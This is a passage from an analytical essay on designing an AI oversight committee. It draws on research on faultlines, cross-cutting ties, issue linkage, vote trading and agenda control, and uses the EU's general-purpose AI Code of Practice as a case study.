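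However, an automatic hold would be a poor safeguard without new tests that produce better evidence. If members were still right only 70 per cent of the time, and ignored what they had learned in the first round, the committee would release 19 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 16 per cent under a single majority vote, because a dangerous model would get two chances to pass. The committee also has to be able to meet quickly. Meta's board gives at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, which is longer than the whole review period in Hassabis's proposal, though remote meetings need only two days' notice.

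Economists would object that a minority veto invites hold-up, where someone blocks a decision to be paid for allowing it. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to a lab and all five members must approve. If each member demanded a concession worth $30 million, the total would be $150 million and the lab would give up, even if everyone thought the model was safe. Instead of money, an official might want cheaper access for the government, and another lab's representative might want support on a different issue. If four votes were enough, the lab could ignore the most demanding member and negotiate with the other four.

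The risk that a member will block a release to extract concessions is a good reason not to let one member do so alone. It is a weaker objection to a temporary hold that requires two members, because threatening a 30-day delay gives them less leverage than threatening a permanent veto. The committee could also let only independent members impose holds, so that rival labs could still report a danger but couldn't delay a release to catch up. It could require the members imposing a hold to name a specific danger and the test that would settle whether it exists, and allow only one hold per model unless new evidence appears.

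Labs can also use hold-up. If a new safety rule needs their consent, they can refuse until the committee weakens it, and they lose little by waiting because the existing rules stay in force. A committee that lets two independent members pause a release should therefore be able to adopt its general safety rules by a simple majority, with no veto for the labs.

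## Can the committee be built so that alliances cross stakeholder lines?

Labs are most powerful on a committee when they vote together. In the earlier example of a 15-member committee, five lab representatives who vote as a bloc win 62 per cent of the time. If they split 3–2, the group of three wins only 15 per cent of the time. A founder therefore has good reason to want labs that disagree with each other and find allies among the other members.

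A cross-cutting division is a disagreement that splits constituencies internally, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another. The sociologist Georg Simmel observed in the early twentieth century that modern people belong to many groups that only partly overlap. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Lewis Coser argued that this partial overlap makes conflict milder, because people who take part in many quarrels commit only part of themselves to each, and no single split divides the whole society. Seymour Martin Lipset's *Political Man* similarly argued that voters whose groups all favor the same side are less likely to tolerate opponents than voters whose groups favor different sides.

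Members of an oversight committee might stay on good terms across stakeholder lines simply because they need each other's votes. Suppose Google's representative and a consumer advocate disagree in March about publishing model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a trained model. If the representative needs the advocate's vote on incident reporting in June, he has a reason to stay on good terms with her.

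### Measuring how far divisions cross

In 1969, Michael Taylor and Douglas Rae proposed measuring how much two divisions cross by the share of all pairs of people who are on the same side of one division but on opposite sides of the other.

*Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (Lau and Murnighan, 1998) describes a faultline as a split that appears in a small group when several differences between members line up. Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto later measured a faultline's strength by finding the two-way split that explains the largest share of the variation between members.

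Suppose a committee has eight members, four of whom work for labs. Four members want AI development to go faster and four want it to go slower. The table shows three ways the two differences could combine.

| Who wants faster development | Faultline strength | Share of pairs that cross | Pairs that differ on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four lab members | 1.0 | 0% | 16 of 28 |
| Three lab members and one outsider | 0.63 | 43% | 10 of 28 |
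| Two lab members and two outsiders | 0.5 | 57% | 8 of 28 |

In the first row, splitting the committee by employer also splits it perfectly by view, so the split explains all the variation. It explains only half in the last row, where members' employers are unrelated to their views.

The middle row shows that a founder who can't find a perfect balance can still achieve three quarters of the possible reduction in strength by including one unusual member on each side.

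### Do faultlines harm real groups?

Thatcher and Patel retracted their 2011 meta-analysis of faultlines after finding errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. The best current summary is *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which combines 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It distinguishes dormant faultlines, which exist in a team's makeup, from activated ones, where members see themselves as separate camps.

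In Thatcher and colleagues' 2024 analysis, teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict, but these faultlines were not directly linked to worse performance or lower satisfaction. That contradicts *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (2021), which summarised most small-group research as showing that faultlines impair performance. In the 2024 analysis, the harm depends on whether the faultlines are activated. After controlling for activation, stronger dormant faultlines were associated with more thorough discussion of information, perhaps because members with allies are more willing to speak.

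Boards of directors are the closest of these groups to an oversight committee, and they look less vulnerable. Dormant faultlines were linked to worse performance in teams other than boards and top management, and in laboratory studies. Still, *Board Task-Related Faultlines and Firm Performance* (Kaczmarek, Kimino and Pye, 2012) found that large British companies performed worse when their boards had stronger faultlines in work-related characteristics. But poor performance could instead be the cause of the faultlines, since a struggling company may bring in several new directors at once who differ from the old ones in several respects.

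If activation causes the harm, a committee's procedures matter as well as its membership. Counting votes by chamber, as the Forest Stewardship Council does, would remind members of their constituency at every vote. Seating all the lab representatives together would presumably have a similar effect. A founder may still want chambers to protect a weak constituency, even though they discourage alliances between constituencies.

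Experiments in social psychology suggest that a committee could also encourage such alliances by assigning roles that cut across stakeholder lines. In *Cross-cutting category membership with role assignment*, Marcus-Newhall, Miller and colleagues (1993) divided students into two categories, then formed mixed teams in which each member had a role. Students favoured their own category less when the roles cut across the categories than when everyone from one category had the same role. A committee could pair a lab engineer with an independent member to review cybersecurity, and form another such pair to review biological risks, rather than give the engineers all the technical work and the outsiders all the ethics.

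Other experiments on crossed groups have found a limit to the benefit. People usually rate someone who shares only one group with them below someone who shares both, but above someone who shares neither. In the evenly mixed committee of eight, eight pairs of members still differ in both employer and view. The students' careers also didn't depend on their categories, whereas a lab employee's salary depends on the lab.

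### Joking cousins and civil wars

The best field experiment on cross-cutting ties comes from Mali, where ethnicity poorly predicts how people vote. Malians have a custom called cousinage, in which people with certain surnames treat each other as cousins and exchange standard jokes, even if they have never met. These ties often cross ethnic lines. For example, the Keita are Malinké, and their joking cousins the Coulibaly are Bambara.

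Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, describes how he and Lauren Harrison tested the effect of these ties:

1. They filmed two actors giving the same typical campaign speech.
2. They recruited people from every neighbourhood of the capital, Bamako, and asked for their surnames and ethnic identities.
3. Each person watched the speech alone and heard a randomly assigned surname for the politician. It made him a joking cousin or not, and a member of the viewer's ethnic group or not. Some viewers heard no surname, and others heard their own.
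4. Viewers then rated the speech and the politician, and answered whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

*Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting* (Dunning and Harrison, 2009) reports that both kinds of tie made the politician's promises more credible. Neither became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate, which Dunning and Harrison offer as one explanation for the weak link between ethnicity and voting in Mali. Because the surname was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference in ratings. The experiment may understate the effect, because viewers in early trials guessed the politician's ethnicity correctly only 75 per cent of the time and were worse at recognising cousins.

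Labs in a stag hunt also need credible promises. But Malians inherit their joking cousins from alliances that families formed long ago, and everyone expects the relationship to be friendly. Two people who happen to agree about open model weights have much less reason to trust each other. The experiment also measured individuals' opinions of a politician on a screen, not how group members bargain.

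Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, compared more than 100 countries and found that civil war was on average almost twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such countries find it harder to recruit, control and communicate with members of their own ethnic group. On a committee, divisions that cut across stakeholder groups might likewise make it harder for one lab to organise the others against a safety rule, or for a safety campaigner to organise the members from outside the labs.

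Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the Mali experiment. The finding may also not extend to milder conflicts. Selway's later review, *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2017), covered more than fifty studies of inequality between groups, where ethnic divisions line up with economic or political ones. He found good evidence that such inequality makes civil war more likely, but no consistent results for riots. An argument between committee members is far milder than a riot, so the figure of twelve is almost no guide to how much a committee would gain.

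*Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict* (Robertson and Pop-Eleches, 2011) uses survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan to argue that cross-cutting divisions alone don't produce cooperation between ethnic groups, and that much depends on how the divisions are structured. Designers of an AI oversight committee would therefore need to find out which disagreements actually split the labs.

### Where the labs disagree with each other

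| Division | Does it split the labs? | Does it split anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower development | Yes, Meta against most of the others | Governments |
| Open release of model weights | Yes, with Anthropic the most closed | Researchers and civil society |
| Present or extreme harms | Somewhat | Researchers and civil society, deeply |
| National rivalry | Mostly American labs against Chinese ones | Governments, and Nvidia against some labs |
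| Large or small developers | No, it mostly unites them | Smaller developers against the labs |

The clearest division is over the pace of development. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month's events. Among governments, President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", while Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, offered to discuss how the EU could support the labs' efforts to slow down. Meta's representative might therefore vote with an American official against a European official and the other four labs.

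Labs also differ on releasing model weights openly. Zuckerberg defended the practice in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Google, OpenAI and xAI have released the weights of some models but not others, and Anthropic has kept Claude's weights private. Outside the labs, some campaigners see open weights as protection against a few companies controlling AI, while others fear they will help terrorists.

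Outsiders are more divided than labs over whether to worry more about present or extreme harms. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zuckerberg didn't sign it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears. Some of the best-known critics of AI companies, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, have argued that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from the harm that AI does now. A lab could therefore have one independent researcher as an ally and another as an opponent on a rule about extreme risks.

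National rivalry is less likely to divide the labs on a committee if they are all American, because it gives them a common opponent. Some American executives still disagree about selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei has opposed and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended. Adding a Chinese lab would divide the labs along national lines, but it might also make them unwilling to share anything confidential.

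The division between large and small developers pushes the large labs to side with each other. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. A seat for a smaller developer would give Ferguson an ally within the industry. That developer would not always oppose the large labs, though, since even Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call.

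These divisions overlap. Meta and Anthropic, for example, are on opposite sides on pace, openness and extreme harms. A committee chosen only to break up the lab bloc could therefore split into a cautious camp and a fast-moving one, each containing labs, officials and researchers. Members who don't fit either camp would help, such as a safety researcher who favours open weights. Among the labs, xAI is a partial example, since Elon Musk endorsed a slowdown and his company has released some of its models' weights.

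### What a mixed committee costs

Suppose a committee has one seat each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and five for outsiders. If four of the lab members and all five outsiders favour a slowdown, the faultline strength is 0.76, because employer is almost the only difference between members. Replacing two of those outsiders with people who oppose a slowdown reduces the strength to 0.57. But it also reduces the vote for a slowdown from 9–1 to 7–3, which is not enough if the committee requires a three-quarters majority.

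A founder who already knows which decision is right would therefore do better to choose members who support it. Mixing makes more sense for a standing committee that will face many decisions, some of them unforeseen. Mixing also gives Meta a reason to take part, since its representative would have allies.

### Members may vote for their employer anyway

A lab can tell its representative how to vote and replace one who disobeys, whatever that person privately believes. The earlier measure of faultline strength gives employer and view equal weight. If employer gets three times the weight of view, the evenly mixed committee of eight scores 0.75 instead of 0.5, so it is closer to two solid camps than its members' opinions suggest.

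The best response is to rely on differences between the labs' own positions. A Meta employee who privately wants a slowdown does little to help alliances cross stakeholder lines if Meta decides her vote. But if Meta and Anthropic disagree as companies, their representatives will vote against each other because they follow instructions. When filling lab seats, the committee's founder should therefore look at what each company has committed to. Personal views matter more for independent members, who don't answer to an employer on the committee.

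Published positions aren't a fully reliable guide to how a lab will vote either. Amodei's September essay proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to verify labs' safety measures. That same month, Fladgate reports, Anthropic said it had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and the two kinds of access differ, but a committee would be unwise to assume that Anthropic will vote for every testing rule. Labs that disagree about a general slowdown may also unite against a particular rule that is expensive for all of them. Cross-cutting divisions can do little about that, so the number of lab votes still matters.

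### Torn members may go quiet

People who feel pulled in two directions may withdraw rather than look for a compromise. In a study of the 1940 US presidential election, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet found that voters under conflicting pressures decided later and often lost interest in the campaign. Diana Mutz (2002) found in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* that Americans whose acquaintances disagreed with them politically were less likely to take part in politics.

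Committee members have a duty to attend, so they can't withdraw as easily as voters, but they can still avoid difficult subjects. This is most likely when nobody else on the committee shares a member's combination of employer and view. The committee with only one unusual member on each side has this problem. Its one lab employee who wants slower development disagrees with her lab colleagues about pace, and the outsiders who agree with her may distrust her employer. Having two people in each combination gives every member at least one colleague in the same position, which is probably a greater benefit than the small further reduction in faultline strength.

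The committee can also have members write down their assessment of a model before the discussion, so that a torn member's information reaches the others even if she says little in the meeting.

### Choosing for views can look like packing

Whoever chooses members for their opinions can determine the committee's decisions. A government that wanted fast development could appoint two mild sceptics, fill the remaining seats with supporters, and call the committee balanced. The losing side would have good reason to suspect this even if the government had acted honestly.

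Ignoring candidates' views doesn't produce a neutral committee, because experts from the same few institutions often think alike. US law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. An AI committee could make such a rule harder to abuse by publishing in advance which disagreements it wants represented, and by judging candidates' views by what they have written or signed. If several bodies appoint members, the rules could also require each to choose people from both sides of at least one of those disagreements.

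The balance won't last without adjustment. The heads of the four labs had not publicly endorsed a slowdown before September 2026, so a committee that a founder had carefully balanced on pace in August would have been lopsided a month later. Reappointing members whenever opinions shift would destroy their independence. It would be safer to correct the balance as terms end and, more often, to change the mixed pairs that work on each risk, since changing the pairs doesn't require anyone to lose a seat.

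## Should issues be decided together or one at a time?

Labs and public members can disagree on every proposal and still reach a deal if they care most about different ones. Suppose a committee is considering two proposals. One would require labs to report safety incidents, and the other would replace several overlapping audits with a single evaluation standard. The numbers are each side's gains or losses, in arbitrary units.

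| Proposal | Labs | Public members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Single evaluation standard | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | +6 |

Issue linkage means deciding two or more issues as one package so that each side gains on something. Suppose a committee is considering incident reporting and a single standard, and both sides must consent. If it decides the issues one at a time, the labs block incident reporting, the public members block the single standard, and nothing changes. A package containing both passes because both sides come out ahead.

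In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) argued that linking issues could help countries complete more agreements that benefit both sides. Linkage had a worse reputation at the time, when most of the linkages in the news seemed to be attempts by governments to use their power on one issue to get their way on another. Sebenius, in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used international cases to show that adding an issue can make an agreement possible, but can also give one side all the gains.

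The labs could exploit the package by adding a five-year freeze on new testing rules, worth +3 to them and −3.5 to the public members. The package would then give the labs +5 and the public members +0.5. If the public members could only accept or reject it, they would accept, although they would much prefer the original deal, so they need the right to propose a package of their own.

Larger packages also take longer to negotiate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) traces this point back to these early writers. Ten proposals can be combined into 1,013 different packages, compared with only one for two proposals.

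### Deals at someone else's expense

Now suppose that small developers, who have no seat on the committee, lose 7 from the package because the single standard suits companies with large compliance teams. The labs and the public members still vote for it, but the total falls from +6 to −1. Their combined gain of 6 is too small to compensate the small developers. An exemption that cut the small developers' loss to 2 would raise the total to +4, if it didn't reduce the others' gains.

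A real committee can't add up gains and losses this neatly, because a lab's profit and the public's safety have no common unit. But before voting on a package, the committee can at least ask people who aren't members what they would lose if it passed.

Having a seat doesn't guarantee protection either. Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that a series of trades can leave every member of a committee worse off, even though each trade benefits the two members who make it. In their example, three members vote on six motions by simple majority. If all six pass, each member gains 3 points from each of two motions and 2 points from each of another two, but loses 4 points on each of the remaining two. Without trades, every motion passes by two votes to one.

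| Stage | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades, all six motions pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After members 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After members 1 and 2 also trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After members 1 and 3 also trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade defeats two motions. Each trader gives up a motion worth 2 to them to defeat one worth −4, and so gains 2. The third member loses two motions worth 3 each. Three trades defeat all the motions, leaving each member with 0 instead of 2.

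Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox can occur even when decisions must be unanimous, so a stricter voting threshold doesn't remove it. Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was probably beneficial and the danger came from systematic trading. The three members in their example could escape by agreeing together to undo all the trades. That is a reason to negotiate packages openly in the full committee, where members outside a deal can object or make a better offer, instead of letting pairs of members make private deals.

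### Do people trade votes well?

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put 85 Columbia University students into committees of five that voted on two or three motions. Each student began with one vote per motion and could see what every member stood to gain. For two or three minutes, students could offer a vote on one motion in exchange for a vote on another. A computer then cast all the votes the way their holders wanted, and the students earned money for each motion that went their way.

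Nearly all the committees traded votes, and about two thirds of the rounds ended with no pair of members able to gain from another trade. But only 17 to 26 per cent of trades, depending on the set-up, immediately benefited both traders. Many of the others moved votes that couldn't change any result. In committees with three motions, 12 to 14 per cent of trades left both traders worse off by the end of the round, while only 4 to 6 per cent left both better off. The most common final result was the one the committee would have reached without trading.

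The experiment couldn't test whether a good package would help, because in all three set-ups the result without trading already gave the highest total payoff. It does show that people struggle to predict how a chain of trades will end, even with only three motions and complete information. Members of an AI committee would know less about each other's payoffs, though they would have months to think and could talk.

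Committee members would also have to trust each other, because they can only promise to support something later, whereas the students exchanged votes that nobody could take back. Casella and Macé (2020, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*) describe experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on one issue after another and could return favours but couldn't make binding deals. Cooperation was partial, and issues that came up early passed more often than later ones.

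Suppose the AI committee adopts the single evaluation standard in January in return for the labs' promise to support incident reporting in June. By June the labs have already gained 4 and would lose 2 by keeping the promise. A committee that wants a package should therefore adopt both parts in one vote, or specify that neither takes effect without the other, even though starting with an easy issue may have other advantages.

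Casella and Macé are more optimistic about letting members shift their own votes between issues, for example by giving each member ten votes to spread across five decisions. Members who feel strongly about an issue then have more influence over it without making deals, and both theory and experiments suggest modest gains over ordinary majority voting. On an AI committee, though, the labs would probably save their votes for whichever safety rule would cost them the most.

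### Who decides what goes to a vote?

Under majority rule, the order of votes can decide the result. Suppose a committee's three members are a lab representative, an official and a campaigner, and they are considering these packages:

- **Tests:** long testing before release, but no incident reporting
- **Reports:** rapid incident reporting, but no testing
- **Light:** short tests and slow reports

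| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab representative | Reports | Light | Tests |
| Official | Light | Tests | Reports |
| Campaigner | Tests | Reports | Light |

Reports beats Light by two votes to one, Light beats Tests, and Tests beats Reports, so any option the committee chooses could lose to another. If the campaigner chairs the committee, she can get her favourite, Tests, by holding the vote between Reports and Light first and then putting the winner, Reports, against Tests. As chair, the lab representative or the official could get their own favourite by choosing a different order.

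This assumes that members always vote for the package they like better. If the lab representative sees what the campaigner is doing, he can vote for Light in the first round because Light, unlike Reports, can beat Tests. The order still matters, but the chair needs to predict how far ahead the others will look.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a majority votes on several issues at once, every possible package loses to some other package unless members' preferences happen to balance in an unusual way. If members don't look ahead, someone who controls the agenda can lead them through a series of majority votes to almost any result, including one that most of them dislike.

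An agenda-setter can also choose what goes into each package. Casella and Macé illustrate this with a result by Câmara and Eguia, which works for three labs that each want an exemption from a safety rule. Suppose each exemption is worth 3 to the lab that gets it and costs the other two labs 2 each. Separately, each exemption fails by two votes to one. All three together also fail, because each lab would lose 1 overall. But a chair who wants the exemptions can cut each one in half and combine the halves into three bills:

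1. Half of A's exemption and half of B's, which A and B support because each gains 0.5.
2. Half of A's exemption and half of C's, which A and C support.
3. Half of B's exemption and half of C's, which B and C support.

All three bills pass, and every lab ends up with −1, a result they would have rejected in a single vote on all three. Public members could lose a good safety rule the same way, through separate votes that each grant a partial exemption.

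Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1979 that majority voting can settle on a stable result if each issue has its own subcommittee and nobody may attach other issues to its proposals. Suppose the lab representative wants 10 days of testing before release, the campaigner wants 30 and the official wants 60. If the vote concerns nothing else, and each member prefers whatever is closest to their own number, 30 days beats every alternative. They could vote separately on the deadline for incident reports.

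But separate votes rule out useful packages as well as harmful ones. In the first example, where both sides had to consent, they would leave the committee with neither incident reporting nor a single standard. They also give power to whoever decides what each subcommittee covers and who sits on it. If labs held most of the seats on the testing subcommittee, it might choose 10 days.

### How the EU divided up its code

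The EU faced these choices when it prepared its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three each covered one part of managing serious risks: assessing them, reducing them by technical means, and governing them within the company. According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the process had nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics and civil society groups.

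The participants could comment on drafts but not vote on the text, so they had no votes to trade. The chairs decided which comments to accept. When the Commission received the final version in July 2025, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. That is true in that stakeholders contributed ideas, but the chairs had most of the agenda power. This made the chairs hard to outmanoeuvre, but it also meant that no company had committed itself to the result.

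The final code has three chapters, each with its own authors. One covers transparency, one covers copyright, and the third, Safety and Security, combines the work of the three groups on risk. A company could therefore accept the safety rules and reject the copyright rules, but it couldn't agree to assess risks without also agreeing to govern them. Keeping the safety measures together was probably wise, because a lab might otherwise have promised to look for dangers without promising to act on them.

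The safety chapter is itself a large package. Its eighth commitment requires companies to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, to give those people enough staff, money and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how to interpret this commitment. Companies may therefore have signed the same text with different expectations of what they would have to do.

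### Did separate chapters win cooperation?

The table shows who had signed by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The code as a whole | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek |

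The list has shrunk since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, but all the best-known ones remain. Fewer than 21 companies accepted a burden for the sake of safety, because the safety chapter is only relevant to the few that make the most advanced models. For the others, signing it is optional and adds little burden.

The best safety argument for separate chapters is that xAI signed the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter. It called the copyright rules an over-reach, so it might well have refused a code that it had to accept or reject as a whole. Copyright holders could reasonably complain that the separation weakened their position, because a single package might have made xAI accept the copyright rules too if it wanted the benefits of signing the safety chapter badly enough.

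Most large developers didn't use the option to sign only some chapters. Google publicly criticised parts of the code, including its treatment of copyright, but signed all of it. Meta refused all three chapters, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. So separate chapters may have gained one lab's partial cooperation, and they don't seem to have caused other leading labs to drop the more burdensome parts. Only one company is in the middle row, so the list doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

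Companies that refused a chapter are also still bound by the AI Act, which applies whether or not they sign the code. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for all the requirements that apply to its models. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signing was attractive partly because companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. If a voluntary committee let labs choose which chapters to sign, no law would require them to meet the standards in the others, so a lab could avoid a chapter's requirements by not signing it.

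The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first legally binding requests for information, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security and independent testing, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received them. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both had signed the whole code, so signing doesn't exempt a company from questioning. It is too early to say whether signatories are safer than other companies.

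### What should a committee never trade?

Deciding two issues as a package is most useful when neither could pass alone, each side cares more about a different one, and the people the package would burden have a say. A package is also easier to defend if its parts are related. For example, incident reporting and a common evaluation standard both concern what labs must disclose. But a lab that demands lower taxes in return for incident reports is using safety to get an unrelated benefit.

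If a safety measure could pass by itself, packaging it with other issues only lets its opponents demand concessions in return. Suppose the committee can adopt incident reporting by simple majority and has the votes. Passing it alone would give the public members +5 without conceding anything, compared with +4 from the package. Waiting for a package could also delay the measure while members argue about the other issues. The public members should pass the measure on its own, even though this leaves them with less to offer the labs later.

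Committee members should never bargain over whether a particular model is safe to release. They can reasonably compromise on rules, which can be somewhat stricter or looser, but a concession on audits doesn't make a model less dangerous. In the earlier committee of five, where each member misjudges a model 30 per cent of the time, a simple majority releases 16 per cent of dangerous models. If one member has promised to approve regardless, that rises to 35 per cent, and if two have, it rises to 66 per cent.

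The same applies to emergency pauses, evaluators' findings, and whether a member has a conflict of interest. The rest of the committee relies on these to find out what is true, so a deal on any of them would also corrupt its later decisions. Members can still bargain over how long tests should last, who pays for them, how quickly labs must report minor incidents, and which small developers are exempt.

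A ban on trading release decisions would be hard to enforce if the same people also negotiated the rules, since they could return favours without mentioning a deal. It would be safer to give release decisions to a separate panel of independent members who vote on nothing else and so have nothing to trade. However, they would know less about what the labs had agreed to in the negotiations.

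## Does starting with a neutral project lead to harder cooperation later?

A committee that can't yet agree on a demanding safety rule could start with an easier, neutral project, meaning a joint task that benefits all members and favours none of their competing positions. Labs might, for example, compile a shared list of known attacks on AI models. The claim is that members who complete such a project will later find it easier to accept measures that require sacrifices from them.

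A neutral project could lead to harder cooperation later because members learn that the others keep their promises, or because they start to see one another as colleagues. The project may also leave behind staff and procedures that members can use for later tasks. The evidence is best for members learning that others keep their promises, but it mostly concerns projects that require gradually more of their members.

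### Does working together turn rivals into colleagues?

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes such as penknives. The groups were soon burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't help. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. At first the boys went back to name-calling as soon as they had solved a problem. But after several problems, Eagles made up 36 per cent of the friends the Rattlers named, up from 6 per cent, and Rattlers made up 23 per cent of the friends the Eagles named, up from 8 per cent.

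Gina Perry, who went through Sherif's archive for *The Lost Boys* (2018), argues that his staff did much to stir up the hostility. If so, the boys may have got along better later partly because the staff stopped provoking them. Perry also describes an earlier study, which Sherif abandoned, in upstate New York in 1953, where the boys had time to make friends before he split them into groups. Staff secretly damaged their belongings so that each group would blame the other, but the boys stayed on good terms and came to suspect the staff.

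The abandoned 1953 study is in one way more relevant to a committee than Robbers Cave, because the friendly contact came before the competition rather than after it. But the boys in that study could unite against the adults, and nobody at either camp had to give up much for the other group. Joint work may well make engineers from rival labs friendlier, but getting a lab to delay a product worth billions is much harder, especially since the engineers who become friends usually don't decide on releases.

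### Can small promises build trust for larger ones?

In *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006), Andreoni and Samuelson had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. They kept the total at stake the same but varied how it was split between the two rounds. Partners did best when the second round was worth more than the first. In a later experiment they ran with Michael Kuhn, players who could choose the split learned to start small.

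The second project shouldn't be too much larger than the first, though. A lab that plans to cheat in the second has good reason to behave well in the first, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are much higher. If the second project multiplies all the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma by ten, such a lab gives up 1 by being careful in the first project. If this wins its rival's trust, the lab then gets 40 by racing against a careful rival, instead of 20 against one that also races.

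Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested larger groups in *One Step at a Time*. Everyone in a group gained if all contributed, but contributors lost out if anyone held back. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some began with low stakes and then jumped to high ones, and some moved up in steps. The groups that moved up in steps coordinated best at high stakes. A committee that published some principles and then asked for a veto over releases would be jumping from low to high stakes rather than moving up in steps.

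A committee can also start with few members. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) describes an experiment using a game in which everyone's pay depended on whoever made the least effort. Groups that started large never coordinated well, but groups that started as pairs and grew slowly could coordinate well if newcomers knew the group's history. In a stag hunt where each lab is independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, a lab with one rival can be 90 per cent sure that everyone else will be careful, while a lab with eleven rivals can be only 31 per cent sure.

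The participants in these experiments played for small sums and quickly saw what the others had done, whereas a lab may not learn for months that a rival broke a promise. The participants also repeated the same kind of task, so the results support starting with a small version of the hard task more than starting with any easy task.

### What did Europe's coal and steel project leave behind?

In 1952, through the European Coal and Steel Community, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority that could fine companies for breaking its rules. Five years later the same six countries agreed to create a common market. The new organisations shared a court and a parliamentary assembly with the Community, so the governments didn't have to build separate ones.

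The political scientist Ernst Haas called this kind of growth "spillover" in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). In his theory, joint control of one industry causes problems that members can solve only by cooperating on related industries. Businesses and unions that benefit then press for more cooperation, and officials in the central institutions encourage them.

The process was less reliable than the theory suggested. In 1954, two years after the High Authority was set up, the French parliament stopped a plan for a common European army. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from the main meetings of ministers for about half a year, partly because he opposed majority voting. Haas conceded that he had underrated national leaders like de Gaulle, and in 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Andrew Moravcsik later argued that the major steps in integration came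 mainly from bargains between governments pursuing commercial interests.

Coal and steel was hardly an easy start either. The rules were binding from the beginning and covered industries that a country needed to wage war. France gained secure access to German coal, while West Germany escaped some of the Allied controls on its industry. That looks more like a package deal than a neutral project. An AI committee can still copy the institution-building, for instance by using its first project to set up secure computers for testing and standard contracts for sharing secrets.

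### High compliance may mean that little was asked

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, gave the most serious objection to starting with easy agreements. They were answering scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties without any threat of punishment, and who inferred that enforcement matters little. The argument applies to labs almost unchanged:

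1. Members choose which agreements to join, and mostly join those they expect to keep.
2. These agreements tend to be shallow, meaning that they ask for little beyond what members would have done anyway.
3. Members keep shallow agreements without punishment because they gain little by cheating.
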